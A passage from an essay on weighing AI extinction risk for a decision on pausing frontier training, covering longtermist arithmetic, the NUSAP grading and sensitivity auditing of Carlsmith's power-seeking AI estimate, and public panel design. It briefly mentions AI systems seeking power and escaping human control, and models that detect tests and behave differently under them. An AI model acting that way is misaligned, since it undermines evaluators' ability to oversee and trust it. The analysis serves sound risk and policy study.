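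In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also objects to the phrase "one millionth of one percentage point". To produce 10¹⁶ lives, humanity would have to survive ten million centuries in a row. Even a one-in-100-million chance of that requires an existential risk of about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is today. The seemingly tiny reduction is therefore enormous, and it would have to last longer than anyone can plan.

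Other dangers matter too, because preventing one catastrophe is less useful if another soon follows. Thorstad reworked an estimate of the cost of reducing the risk of biological catastrophe. In one version, the original cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. It rose to between $7,100 and $20,000 when he included a total existential risk of 20% per century, but hardly changed with a total risk of 1%.

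Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, people have recently gained the power to destroy themselves and will become much safer if they learn to manage it. Thorstad agrees that this could save the argument, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. He calculates that removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk would be worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, but only 0.4 centuries if it lasts 20 centuries.

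Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop in risk. Some longtermists hope humanity will grow wiser but say little about how this would cut the risk enough. Others point out that richer societies have more to lose and can spend more on safety. Thorstad answers that governments tend to underfund protections that benefit the whole world, and that new safety technology can bring its own dangers. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disagrees with him about whether settling space could reduce the risk enough.

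AI complicates this because it might end the time of perils. A superintelligent system that did what people wanted could help them manage every other danger, including new weapons. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote and leaves it open, but it matters a great deal to the adviser. If it is right, safe AI would make the future longer and a bad outcome would end it. This century's risk from AI would then deserve far more weight than Thorstad's simple model gives it, but so would any delay in getting AI's protection against other dangers.

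### Whether and how much future lives count

Bostrom's sum counts each person who never comes into existence as a loss. Many philosophers disagree, because they think it is good to make existing people happy but neutral to create more happy people. Extinction is then terrible for those who die but deprives nobody else. On this view the adviser should use the first row of the table, and the pause fails the expected-value test.

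The neutral view makes it hard to explain why it would be wrong to create a person who will only suffer. If a miserable life counts against creating someone, we might expect a good life to count in favour. Bostrom's view has the opposite problem, because it can require living people to make great sacrifices just to make the future population larger.

The adviser can avoid choosing between them by asking how much weight a future life would need for the pause to break even. With 10¹⁶ future lives, each would need to count for only one five-millionth of a life today. This result depends on accepting the figure of 10¹⁶.

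Discounting also reduces the total, because economists often give less weight to later benefits. Bostrom's scenario has about 10 million births a year. If each year's births count 1% less than those of the year before, the billion years add up to only 1 billion lives. With the 8 billion people alive now, a 0.1-point cut in risk would save 9 million lives, so the pause would narrowly fail. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the cut would save 18 million lives, and the pause would pass.

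The main objection to discounting is that the date when someone lives seems a poor reason to value them less. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would count for as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. A better reason to discount is that future people may never exist, but Thorstad's model already includes that possibility as extinction risk, so discounting for it as well would count it twice.

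Discounting can also support a pause. When Bostrom applied a 3% rate to people alive today, the best delay became longer, because the centuries of extra life that AI might bring counted for less, while the danger of dying soon counted for nearly as much as before.

### Values inside the definition

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a small group's values enter the analysis even earlier, in the definition of existential risk. They trace the usual definition to a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that humans should use technology to become something greater, that the best outcome has the largest total wellbeing, and that the far future matters most. They say that few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

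Bostrom's 2013 categories of existential catastrophe include "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp object that this would put a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress in the same class as extinction in a nuclear war.

A pause on advanced AI might amount to permanent stagnation if it became a permanent ban, though a one-year pause would not. A longtermist could count such a ban as a catastrophe, while a supporter counted it as a success. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying how people might die out separately from asking which futures are good. The adviser should therefore ask experts for separate probabilities of extinction and permanent stagnation, as with the different kinds of loss of control.

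They also argue that the field's influence makes its values a public matter, and they want a wider range of people to judge which risks are worth taking. Existential risk has appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, cited Ord.

Readers who answered them online conceded that the definition is ethically loaded, and one thought "extinction risk" might be a clearer term. But they doubted that the philosophy made much practical difference. One argued that someone who wants Earth to keep a population of 8 billion ordinary people for 100,000 years, and who values future generations at 1% of the present one, would often make the same choices as a longtermist. The adviser's figures support this: with 80-year lifespans there would be 10 trillion future lives, which count as 100 billion at 1%, so the pause would save 100 million.

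Another reader saw nothing wrong with longtermists being over-represented in a field that few others care about, just as other groups are in theirs. But a policy such as a pause affects everyone, including people with no interest in the field. The reader answered that democratic lawmaking would bring those people in. That may be true of a bill in Congress, but less so of a decision that a few officials make in a hurry. Some readers also called it undemocratic to ignore future generations, who cannot vote.

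Many longtermists don't accept everything the arithmetic implies. Bostrom called his principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe "at best" a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the paper suggested that concern for existing people might be one part of a fuller ethics, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'".

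In a moral parliament, each moral view gets seats in proportion to how plausible it seems, and the members bargain. Suppose the adviser is 99% confident that only living people count and 1% confident in Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. Weighting the two results in the table by that confidence gives an expected gain of about 100 billion lives, so the view that the adviser almost entirely rejects determines the choice. In a parliament of 100 members, the one member representing that view could not force a pause on the other 99, but she could offer to support them on other questions in return for a shorter pause before the training run that worries her most.

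## Checking the quality of a risk number

The members of a moral parliament would bargain over figures such as a 0.1-point cut in the risk of extinction, and any of them could reasonably ask how good those figures are. A probability of 5% looks the same whether an analyst counted thousands of accidents or guessed. According to *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing*, modellers have technical ways to verify a model, while its users can generally judge only whether it seems plausible and trustworthy. With AI catastrophe, even the modellers have almost nothing to verify their results against, so the adviser needs other ways to check them.

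### Five entries for one number

In a 1990 book, three years before their best-known paper on post-normal science, Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed a notation for numbers used in policy. They called it NUSAP, after its five entries: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, PBL, explains each entry in its guidance on uncertainty. An analyst could use the notation to report Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%.

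The numeral is 5, though it need not be exact. PBL points out that someone who says "a million" does not mean the number between 999,999 and 1,000,001. Likewise, "about 5" is a more honest entry than the 5.1 the multiplication gives.

The unit is percentage probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, as judged in April 2021. The date of the judgment matters because the same author put the figure above 10% a year later. Economists similarly specify the year for sums of money because the value of money changes over time.

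The spread is how far the number might move. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He said his central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

The assessment is a judgement of the number's reliability beyond what the spread captures, and one word such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic" may be enough. Physicists sometimes report a systematic error beside the random one for a similar purpose, though PBL warns that people can estimate systematic error well only in retrospect. For the 5%, the right word is hard to choose. The chain leaves out some paths to catastrophe, so the figure may be optimistic. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that 5% amounts to 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed like "an awful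 lot of confidence". But Carlsmith also gave reasons to think the figure pessimistic. He and many of his friends had chosen to work on existential risk, and he suspected that detailed visions of the future like his own are usually wrong. An analyst might reasonably write "unstable, direction of error unknown".

The last entry, pedigree, is a graded record of how someone produced the number and how good its evidence is. Experts assign the grades using a matrix. This one, shortened from PBL's guidance, was designed for data on pollution emissions.

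| Grade | Proxy (is it the right quantity?) | Empirical basis | Rigour of method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Controlled experiments, large direct samples | Best practice in an established field | Independent measurements of the same thing over a long period |
| 3 | Good fit | Field data, small direct samples | Reliable and common method, or best practice in a young field | Independent measurements of something closely related |
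| 2 | Well correlated, but a different thing | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable, with limited agreement on reliability | Measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses, rules of thumb | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | None visible | None |

### Grading the 5%

If the adviser uses Carlsmith's figure as an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, it should score 2 as a proxy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that people permanently lose power to machines. Losing power is closely related to extinction, but people could lose power and survive, or die out because somebody misused AI.

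The empirical basis earns a 1. He used forecasts of AI progress for the first step. When he discussed whether people would correct early failures, he considered how societies had held back from human cloning and, after accidents, from nuclear power. These are educated guesses, which are better than crude speculation, but nobody has observed any of the later steps.

Rigour also gets a 1. Engineers have long multiplied conditional probabilities this way, but here one person supplied all the probabilities, and he warned that he had not defined the steps precisely enough for a real forecasting contest. A grader who gave more weight to the method than to its inputs might give a 2.

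Validation gets a 0. Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer steps and in positive terms, and reached the same answer each time, but he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, so their agreement is not an independent check.

The total is 4 out of 16, or 0.25 on the scale PBL uses for overall strength. The grade describes how well the number is supported, so a low grade does not mean a low risk. The true risk could be much higher or much lower than the number.

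The validation column of the emissions matrix also fits AI badly. Nobody can validate a forecast of extinction, so careful and careless forecasts would both score close to 0. PBL accepts that different kinds of information need different criteria. For AI forecasts, graders could replace validation with the forecaster's record on related questions whose answers are now known, and add a column for whether the forecaster gains from the answer.

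### Sensitivity auditing

Analysts have two standard ways to test how a model's inputs affect its results. In an uncertainty analysis, they give each uncertain input a range, run the model many times with values from those ranges, and see how widely the results vary. In a sensitivity analysis, they identify which inputs cause most of that variation. Both depend on earlier choices about which inputs to treat as uncertain, how wide to make the ranges, and what to include in the model.

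Sensitivity auditing extends the check to those choices. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, set out seven rules for it. (The title comes from an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a young man.) The rules, in plain words, tell an auditor to:

1. watch for mathematics that serves to impress people
2. hunt for assumptions, including those the modellers have forgotten making
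3. look for uncertainty that someone has played down or exaggerated
4. find the assumptions that matter most before critics do
5. insist that outsiders can see how the model works
6. check that the model answers the right question
7. vary all the uncertain inputs together

*Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) applied the checklist to PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds. In past rounds, some countries exceeded the organisers' 5% limit on leaving out students who should have been eligible, such as recent immigrants. Yet the organisers reported only the standard error of each country's score. A full analysis might have shown that a country's true rank could be anywhere from fifth to twentieth. An ordinary sensitivity analysis could in principle have found that too, but it would not have led to the objection under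 the sixth rule, that the test treats education as a means to economic growth without giving a say to people who think schools are for something else.

Carlsmith followed some of these rules well, publishing every number with his reasons and listing the biases he thought he might have. An auditor would object more under the sixth rule, at least if the adviser wants to use the chain to judge a pause. The chain gives the probability of a catastrophe by 2070, but the adviser needs to know how much a pause would change that probability. Someone who worries most about people seizing power with AI's help would also have built a different chain. Carlsmith said that he had left such cases out, but a minister who sees only "5%" will not know that.

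The third rule applies to both sides of the debate. A campaigner for a pause might quote the 5% without its spread. A company that opposes a pause might exaggerate the uncertainty, as tobacco companies did about the harm from smoking. Saltelli and colleagues, who give the tobacco example, therefore want people from outside the modelling team to take part in the audit, with information they can explore in layers of increasing detail.

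### Changing all six steps at once

The seventh rule is the easiest to apply to the chain. The ranges below are illustrative, not published estimates, and another analyst could defend different ones. The last column shows the final probability when only that step changes while the others keep their original values.

| Step | Low | Original | High | Final probability if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
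| Powerful planning systems become possible | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 3.2% to 7.1% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 3.9% to 6.1% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6% to 9.0% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 3.2% to 6.7% |
| Nearly everyone permanently loses power | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.6% to 9.0% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 4.3% to 5.4% |

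An analyst who changed one step at a time would conclude that the risk is somewhere between 2.6% and 9%. Changing them all together gives a very different impression:

Low: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.003, or about 0.3%  
High: 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.356, or about 36%

The highest result is more than 100 times the lowest, though no single input varies by more than a factor of 3.5. Saltelli and colleagues compare one-at-a-time testing to checking a scaffold by shaking one section while holding the others still. They found that even studies in *Science* and *Nature* had tested inputs one at a time.

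The six steps are unlikely to all be at their lowest values or all at their highest. If a computer draws each value at random from its range, with every value equally likely, about nine results in ten fall between 2% and 12%. But this assumes that errors in different steps are unrelated. Someone who underestimates how hard it is to build safe systems may well also underestimate how hard it is to regain control of unsafe ones. Carlsmith found that sampling narrowed his own range too, and warned that it missed some of the correlations between steps. A realistic range is therefore probably wider than 2% to 12%, though narrower than 0.3% to 36%.

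Dutch researchers combine results like these with pedigree grades in a diagnostic diagram. A weak input does little harm if it hardly affects the answer. Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought very much about the last step, but changing it moves the total by only about a percentage point. The third and fifth steps affect the answer most and have very little evidence behind them, so extra research should go there first. The third is also the step safety researchers would work on during a pause.

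The test also shows when the spread matters for the decision. In the earlier example, a pause that caused 10 million deaths by delaying cures had to cut the risk of extinction by 0.125 percentage points to break even for the people alive today. If that pause lowers the probability of the third step by a tenth and changes nothing else, and if an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, the pause removes a tenth of the total risk and breaks even when that total is 1.25%. It prevents more expected deaths than it causes at the original 5.1% and anywhere between 2% and 12%, and falls short only near the bottom of the full range.

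None of this tests the assumption that a pause changes nothing else. If rivals caught up during the pause, they could raise the fourth step and cancel the gain, as in the earlier example. The effects of a pause on the third and fourth steps therefore need their own ranges.

Ranges can also be wrong. Modellers of a planned store for radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimetre of water a year would seep down through the rock. Then scientists found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the store, which meant water was moving at roughly three metres a year. Sampling within the original range could not have revealed this.

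### When the argument itself is wrong

Researchers who study existential risk have their own reasons to distrust numbers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. They observed that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

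P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is.

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The reader should put the risk at just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They explain that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was wrong when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.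 A model can leave something out, as when an American nuclear test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. A calculation can contain a mistake, such as the confusion of imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars probe in 1999.

Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to show that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would not destroy the Earth, and they put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap. The physicists had taken the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider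 had been running for five years before Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark spotted the problem and produced a new, even lower estimate of the risk.

For AI, the formula matters most when someone claims that a risk is tiny. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe from a new model. If the adviser thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe in that case, the risk is about one in 10,000. With a second, fully independent argument that also has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the overall risk falls to about two in a million. But if both arguments rely on the same tests, and the model can tell when people are testing it, the second argument adds very little.

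The formula hardly changes an estimate like 5%. With a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, the total rises only to 6.5% if the risk in that case is 20%, and falls to 4.6% if it is 1%. Carlsmith also tried, "hazily", to allow for being wrong when he chose his numbers, so applying the formula to them would count some of the doubt twice. Applying it to forecasters' numbers would do the same, because forecasters are supposed to give their overall belief, not the result of a single argument.

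This tool and NUSAP both address doubt about the argument behind a risk number. Ord and colleagues turn that doubt into another probability and get a single, better number, while Funtowicz and Ravetz keep it separate from the number so that a reader can see both. The adviser can use the formula when there is some basis for estimating the chance of error, such as retraction rates. Most of the steps to an AI catastrophe have no such basis, so P(X|not A) would be one more guess, and the adviser would be more candid giving a pedigree. The two traditions deal with flaws in quite similar ways. Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. They also say that judging whether the risk from a newer collider, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, was acceptable would take expertise from beyond theoretical physics.

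### Checking the checks

Pedigree grades are judgements too. The descriptions in each row limit how arbitrary a grader can be, but they do not guarantee that a second panel would give the same grades. Someone could defend giving the 5% a 2 for rigour and a 1 for validation, which would raise its score from 4 to 6 out of 16. Adding up the grades also treats the gap between crude speculation and an educated guess as equal to the gap between field data and a controlled experiment, without good reason.

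One answer is to show the disagreement, as in the kite diagrams that PBL describes. The area within the experts' lowest grades is green, the area between their lowest and highest grades is amber, and the rest is red. A wide amber band means that the experts disagree about how good the evidence is. A single harsh grader can shrink the green area considerably, so the diagram can also show how large that area would be without that person's grades.

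Lo Piano and colleagues go further and argue that the scores matter less than the reflection they prompt. That is probably right, but it makes the method hard to test, since almost any discussion prompts some reflection. In *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment* (2005), Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues reported from four case studies that NUSAP worked on both complex models and simple calculations. Funtowicz and Ravetz co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent test.

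It is harder to say whether an audit has ever changed a decision. After the Dutch health council found a fairly consistent link between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines, the government asked its public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the link were causal. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, on top of about 110. Other researchers later found 35 assumptions behind that estimate. The ones likely to affect it most had the weakest pedigree, and the most troublesome were already in the numbers the institute had borrowed from epidemiologists. Saltelli and colleagues present this as a success for the method but mention no change in policy.

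They also describe an audit of a model that estimated the cost of a large nuclear accident. After seeing the model's 30 or so steps and assumptions, the stakeholders largely rejected it as a tool for policy. The audit changed what people were willing to use as evidence, but that falls short of changing a decision about nuclear power. The Lewis review of the Reactor Safety Study had a clearer official effect, since it led the US regulator to withdraw its endorsement of the study's summary. However, the reviewers used ordinary expert criticism, before either NUSAP or sensitivity auditing existed.

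Timing may explain part of this. The Brookhaven collider was already running when the flaw was discovered, and researchers examined the leukaemia figure years after the institute published it. An adviser who wants an audit to influence a decision about a pause should have it done before the minister sees a number, while the people who built the model can still change it without embarrassment.

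## Choosing participants and running a deliberation

An audit of a risk number needs people from outside the modelling team. Funtowicz and Ravetz would invite everyone with a stake in the issue. Everyone in the world has a stake in a pause in frontier training, but the adviser can bring together perhaps a hundred people. The adviser therefore needs a rule for choosing participants and a plan for what they will do.

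### What outsiders add

Funtowicz and Ravetz thought that people who live with a problem can check research much as a scientist's colleagues do, since they notice its symptoms early and have good reason to question official reassurances. They may also know when to take measurements. For example, if inspectors report only a chemical's yearly average, short peaks that make people ill may not show up, but a neighbour who coughs every Thursday night can tell the inspectors to measure then.

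Neighbours also bring "extended facts", which include anecdotes, informal surveys and official information that reached the public by unofficial routes. The discovery of Lyme disease began with such facts. In 1975 two mothers in Connecticut told health officials that a surprising number of local children had what doctors took for a rare form of arthritis. Their evidence would not have met a medical journal's standards, but it led researchers at Yale to investigate, and by 1982 scientists had identified the bacterium that ticks were spreading.

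Funtowicz and Ravetz saw AIDS research as a clear example of an extended peer community. Patients, carers, journalists and activists questioned which problems researchers chose and how they judged treatments. Funtowicz and Ravetz admitted that this could also interfere with trials. In a double-blind trial, neither doctors nor patients know who is taking the drug and who is taking a dummy pill, and people who expected to die were unwilling to accept that. Some had their pills analysed or shared them with other patients, which made the comparison less reliable. Activists also learned enough about trial design to argue about it with officials, and from 1989 American officials let some patients who could not join a trial take experimental drugs while the trials were under way.

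Some useful knowledge is hard to put into words. Meisch, Bremer and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Peer Communities*, call it tacit knowledge and give the example of knowing when to till a garden. They say it is difficult to communicate this knowledge, decide who represents the people who have it, use it without taking it away from them, and judge its quality. In one project they describe, researchers spend 12 to 18 months inside schools, conservation groups and other institutions before asking the members to examine their own habits. An adviser cannot spend that long, but can ask witnesses to talk through a real case instead of giving only their conclusions.

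### What happened when governments tried it

In *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008), a National Research Council panel advising the American government reviewed several decades of experience with public participation. According to the press summary, *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), well-managed participation improves federal agencies' decisions and makes them more legitimate in the eyes of those affected, which helps agencies carry them out. The panel also found that participation done poorly "has done more harm than good", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008).

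The finding cannot be wrong if reviewers call a process "well-managed" because it turned out well. The panel partly avoided this problem by setting out principles that an agency can follow from the start. But rigorous evaluations were scarce, as Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues had found a few years earlier in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). It is also seldom possible to know what an agency would have decided without public participation.

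Rowe and colleagues officially evaluated one of the largest attempts, Britain's debate on genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2001 an advisory commission told the government to "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist". The government responded with GM Nation?, which ran for six weeks in the summer of 2003 alongside separate reviews of the science and the economics. About 20,000 people attended more than 600 meetings, and people returned some 36,500 questionnaires. Anyone could take part, so as a check the organisers also recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population into ten small groups. These groups met twice, two weeks apart, and in between their members explored the subject and kept diaries.

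GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) contains extracts from the official report, which found that 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and only 2% would accept them in any circumstances. The biotechnology industry objected that public meetings did not represent public opinion. The evaluators tested this by commissioning a survey of 1,363 people chosen to match the population. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported that 36% of those surveyed opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about two in five did neither.

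The questionnaire results were closer to the survey's on some points than on others. Agreement that not enough was known about the long-term health effects was 93% in the questionnaires and 85% in the survey. But only 13% of questionnaire responses agreed that GM crops could benefit developing countries, against 56% in the survey. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, concluded that British opinion was fragmented, with much ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

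Collecting more questionnaires would not have solved the problem. If 36% of the public oppose something, and opponents are three times as likely as everyone else to fill in a questionnaire, then on average about 63% of responses will come from opponents, however many are collected.

(0.36 × 3) ÷ (0.36 × 3 + 0.64) = 63%

Opponents would make up 63% of the replies whether a thousand people answered or a million. The organisers checked a sample of 200 replies for coordinated campaigns and found only three with identical wording, but people can select themselves without anyone coordinating them.

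The organisers had used the 77 people to argue that the meetings did not represent only an activist minority. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. According to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, the organisers then played down that claim and stressed what the small groups showed about how opinions change. After two weeks, members of these groups were more convinced that GM technology could bring medical benefits and more worried about the risks. They wanted to delay GM crops, while just over half of the people in the open debate wanted to ban them. For an adviser considering a temporary pause, the difference between wanting a delay and wanting a ban would matter more than the overall level of unease.

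### Stakeholders or a random sample

Inviting stakeholders brings in knowledge that a random panel may lack. If one adult in 10,000 has tested advanced AI systems, a random panel of 100 people has only a 1% chance of including one of them. A lottery can include people whom stakeholders do not speak for. Most people have no organisation to represent them on AI, and Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*, called it a mistake to confuse stakeholders with the public.

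Even with a lottery, a panel of 40 has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. With 100 members, the chance falls to 0.6%. People who accept the invitation may also care more about the subject than those who decline, so organisers should balance the panel by attitude to AI as well as by age and region. A lottery held in one country also excludes everyone elsewhere who would be affected by the result.

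Sciencewise's *Which Publics?*, a discussion paper written for a British government programme, questions the assumption that participants must always mirror the population. One attentive stakeholder can find a missing path in a risk model, but a group that resembles the population ought to judge how much risk everyone should bear. The adviser can use both by having stakeholders give evidence and a random panel weigh it.

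### Who sets the question

The American panel called "the power to define the questions to be addressed" critical, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2008). The British organisers gave the public some of that power. In November 2002 they held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them with people not already active on the issue, and used the participants' concerns to shape the debate. But a lay panel can miss questions that matter, such as whether a pause would cover models already in training.

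Even the order of the votes can decide the result. The three committee members whose majority preferences ran in a circle might have to choose between a pause, licensing and no limits. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third option wins, provided the members vote according to their preferences.

- Pause against licensing, then the winner against no limits: no limits wins.
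- Licensing against no limits, then the winner against a pause: the pause wins.
- No limits against a pause, then the winner against licensing: licensing wins.

Suppose a majority of a panel prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. If the panel votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option the chair saves for last wins, even though nobody has changed their mind. A panel on frontier training should therefore be able to add options and should rank all of them at once. If the rankings still produce a cycle, the minister needs to know.

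### Who picks the expert witnesses

In the consensus conferences that the Danish Board of Technology pioneered in the 1980s, a small lay panel helps choose experts, questions them and writes a report. Giving the panel a say guards against organisers who invite only experts who agree with them, but people new to a subject may choose the names they recognise. Organisers can instead ask committed advocates on opposing sides to agree on a list, and let the panel call others if its questions remain unanswered.

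The balance between witnesses is harder to settle. If the panel hears one witness from each side, it may think a fringe view has as much support as a common one. The organisers could instead choose witnesses in proportion to opinion in the field, but they would first have to define the field. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert's probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's, so choosing one group over the other would bias the hearing. The organisers should publish how they chose the witnesses and let each side challenge the other's estimates in front of the panel.

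### Consensus or recorded dissent

A shared recommendation is easy for a minister to use, and the need to agree makes people look for terms others can accept. The same pressure can also produce a recommendation so vague that nobody objects, such as a call for AI to be safe, and quieter members may give way just to finish.

A panel that records dissent gives the minister more information. Suppose 60 of its 100 members support a one-year pause, but 25 of those 60 do so only if China also stops. Only 35 members then firmly support a pause by one country alone, and the panel would mislead the minister if it reported only that it "favours a pause". When experts disagree this much, the panel should report its votes, the conditions members attached and the reasons on each side.

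### Advisory or binding

Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006) recall in *On evaluating the GM Nation?* that the British government pledged to consider lay views along with those of its experts. The evaluators found that the GM Nation? debate had little influence on later policy, as participants had suspected at the time. Some thought ministers had already decided. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". In March 2004 the government approved one GM maize in principle after farm trials, but the company withdrew the crop within weeks.

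A binding result would prevent this, but voters cannot remove members of a random panel who get something wrong. Ireland took a middle course on abortion. Its citizens' assembly recommended changing the country's constitutional ban in 2017, parliament called a referendum, and voters approved the change by about two to one in 2018. A referendum on a pause would probably take too long, but the government could promise in advance that, by a fixed date, it will either accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

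### Criticisms and replies

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued in 2002 that advocates of wider participation had merged the question of who has a right to a say with the question of who knows enough to judge the evidence. One of their examples was the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident reached their hills in 1986. Officials first said that restrictions on sheep sales would last three weeks, but some remained until 2012. The officials had relied on research on clay soils, which hold on to radioactive caesium, whereas the hills were peaty. Farmers correctly warned that an experiment would fail because hill sheep do badly in pens. Collins and Evans counted the farmers as experts without certificates. People in London who ate the lamb had as much right to a say about its safety, but lacked the farmers' knowledge.

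Funtowicz and Ravetz invited this criticism when they suggested that complementary medicine might be a model for post-normal science. Patients may choose such treatments, but their choices do not show that the treatments work. One reply is that questions of value and fact cannot be kept entirely apart. Farrell (2011), in *Snow White and the Wicked Problems of the West*, gives the example of carbon nanotubes, which may speed up the early growth of plants. Whether farmers should use them is a question of value, but the answer depends on how reliable the uncertain research is. This is a good reason for the two groups to meet, but it does not make their judgements interchangeable. The adviser should still not ask a random panel to vote on the probability of extinction.

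Critics also point out that an official process may be only one of several reviewing the same issue. Johansen and Upham (2019), in *The post-normal politics and science of wind power planning*, studied plans for wind farms close to the Danish shore. Denmark has a fairly open planning system, yet the public objected, the governing coalition was unstable and the environmental assessments were uncertain. They concluded that such disputes normally have several extended peer communities, many of them self-organised. AI already has rival groups of this kind, including company employees, forecasters and campaigners for a pause, and none of them has to accept a panel's findings. Farrell argues that outsiders will review contested science whether or not anyone invites them, so governments can only choose how to manage that review. A panel could ask the rival groups to answer the same questions in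 public, which they have little reason to do on their own.

Participation can do damage when people use it to cast doubt on sound science. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, set up an advisory panel on AIDS that included people who denied that HIV caused the disease. His government then delayed giving out antiretroviral drugs, and researchers at Harvard later estimated that more than 330,000 people died because of the delay. Funtowicz and Ravetz knew that some participants ignore any evidence against their case, and that others treat scientists as "hired guns". They asked whether such people belong in an extended peer community, but proposed no rule for excluding them. The South African case suggests that a panel should be able to reopen a question only when somebody can name the evidence in dispute, and that treatment should continue while the panel deliberates.

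Delay alone is a weaker objection. The Society of Environmental Journalists reported that the American panel thought the time spent involving the public was usually worth it. But a long deliberation about frontier training helps opponents of a pause if companies keep training in the meantime, and supporters if companies have already stopped. The government should therefore set the end date and an interim rule on training before the panel meets.

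### Who knows anything about an AI catastrophe?

The mothers, patients and farmers in these cases had lived with the problem. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, but some people may have seen the early stages of one. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor wrote memos urging his employer to warn other plants, but no warning went out. Eighteen months later, the same sequence partly melted the core at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse operators had never experienced a meltdown, but they knew something about how one could begin that few analysts outside the industry knew.

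| Group | What its members may have seen | What it could help to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | How models behave before release, and whether deadlines cut safety work short | How hard it is to build safe systems |
| Evaluators | What tests miss, and signs that a model behaves differently under test | Whether several safeguards share one weakness |
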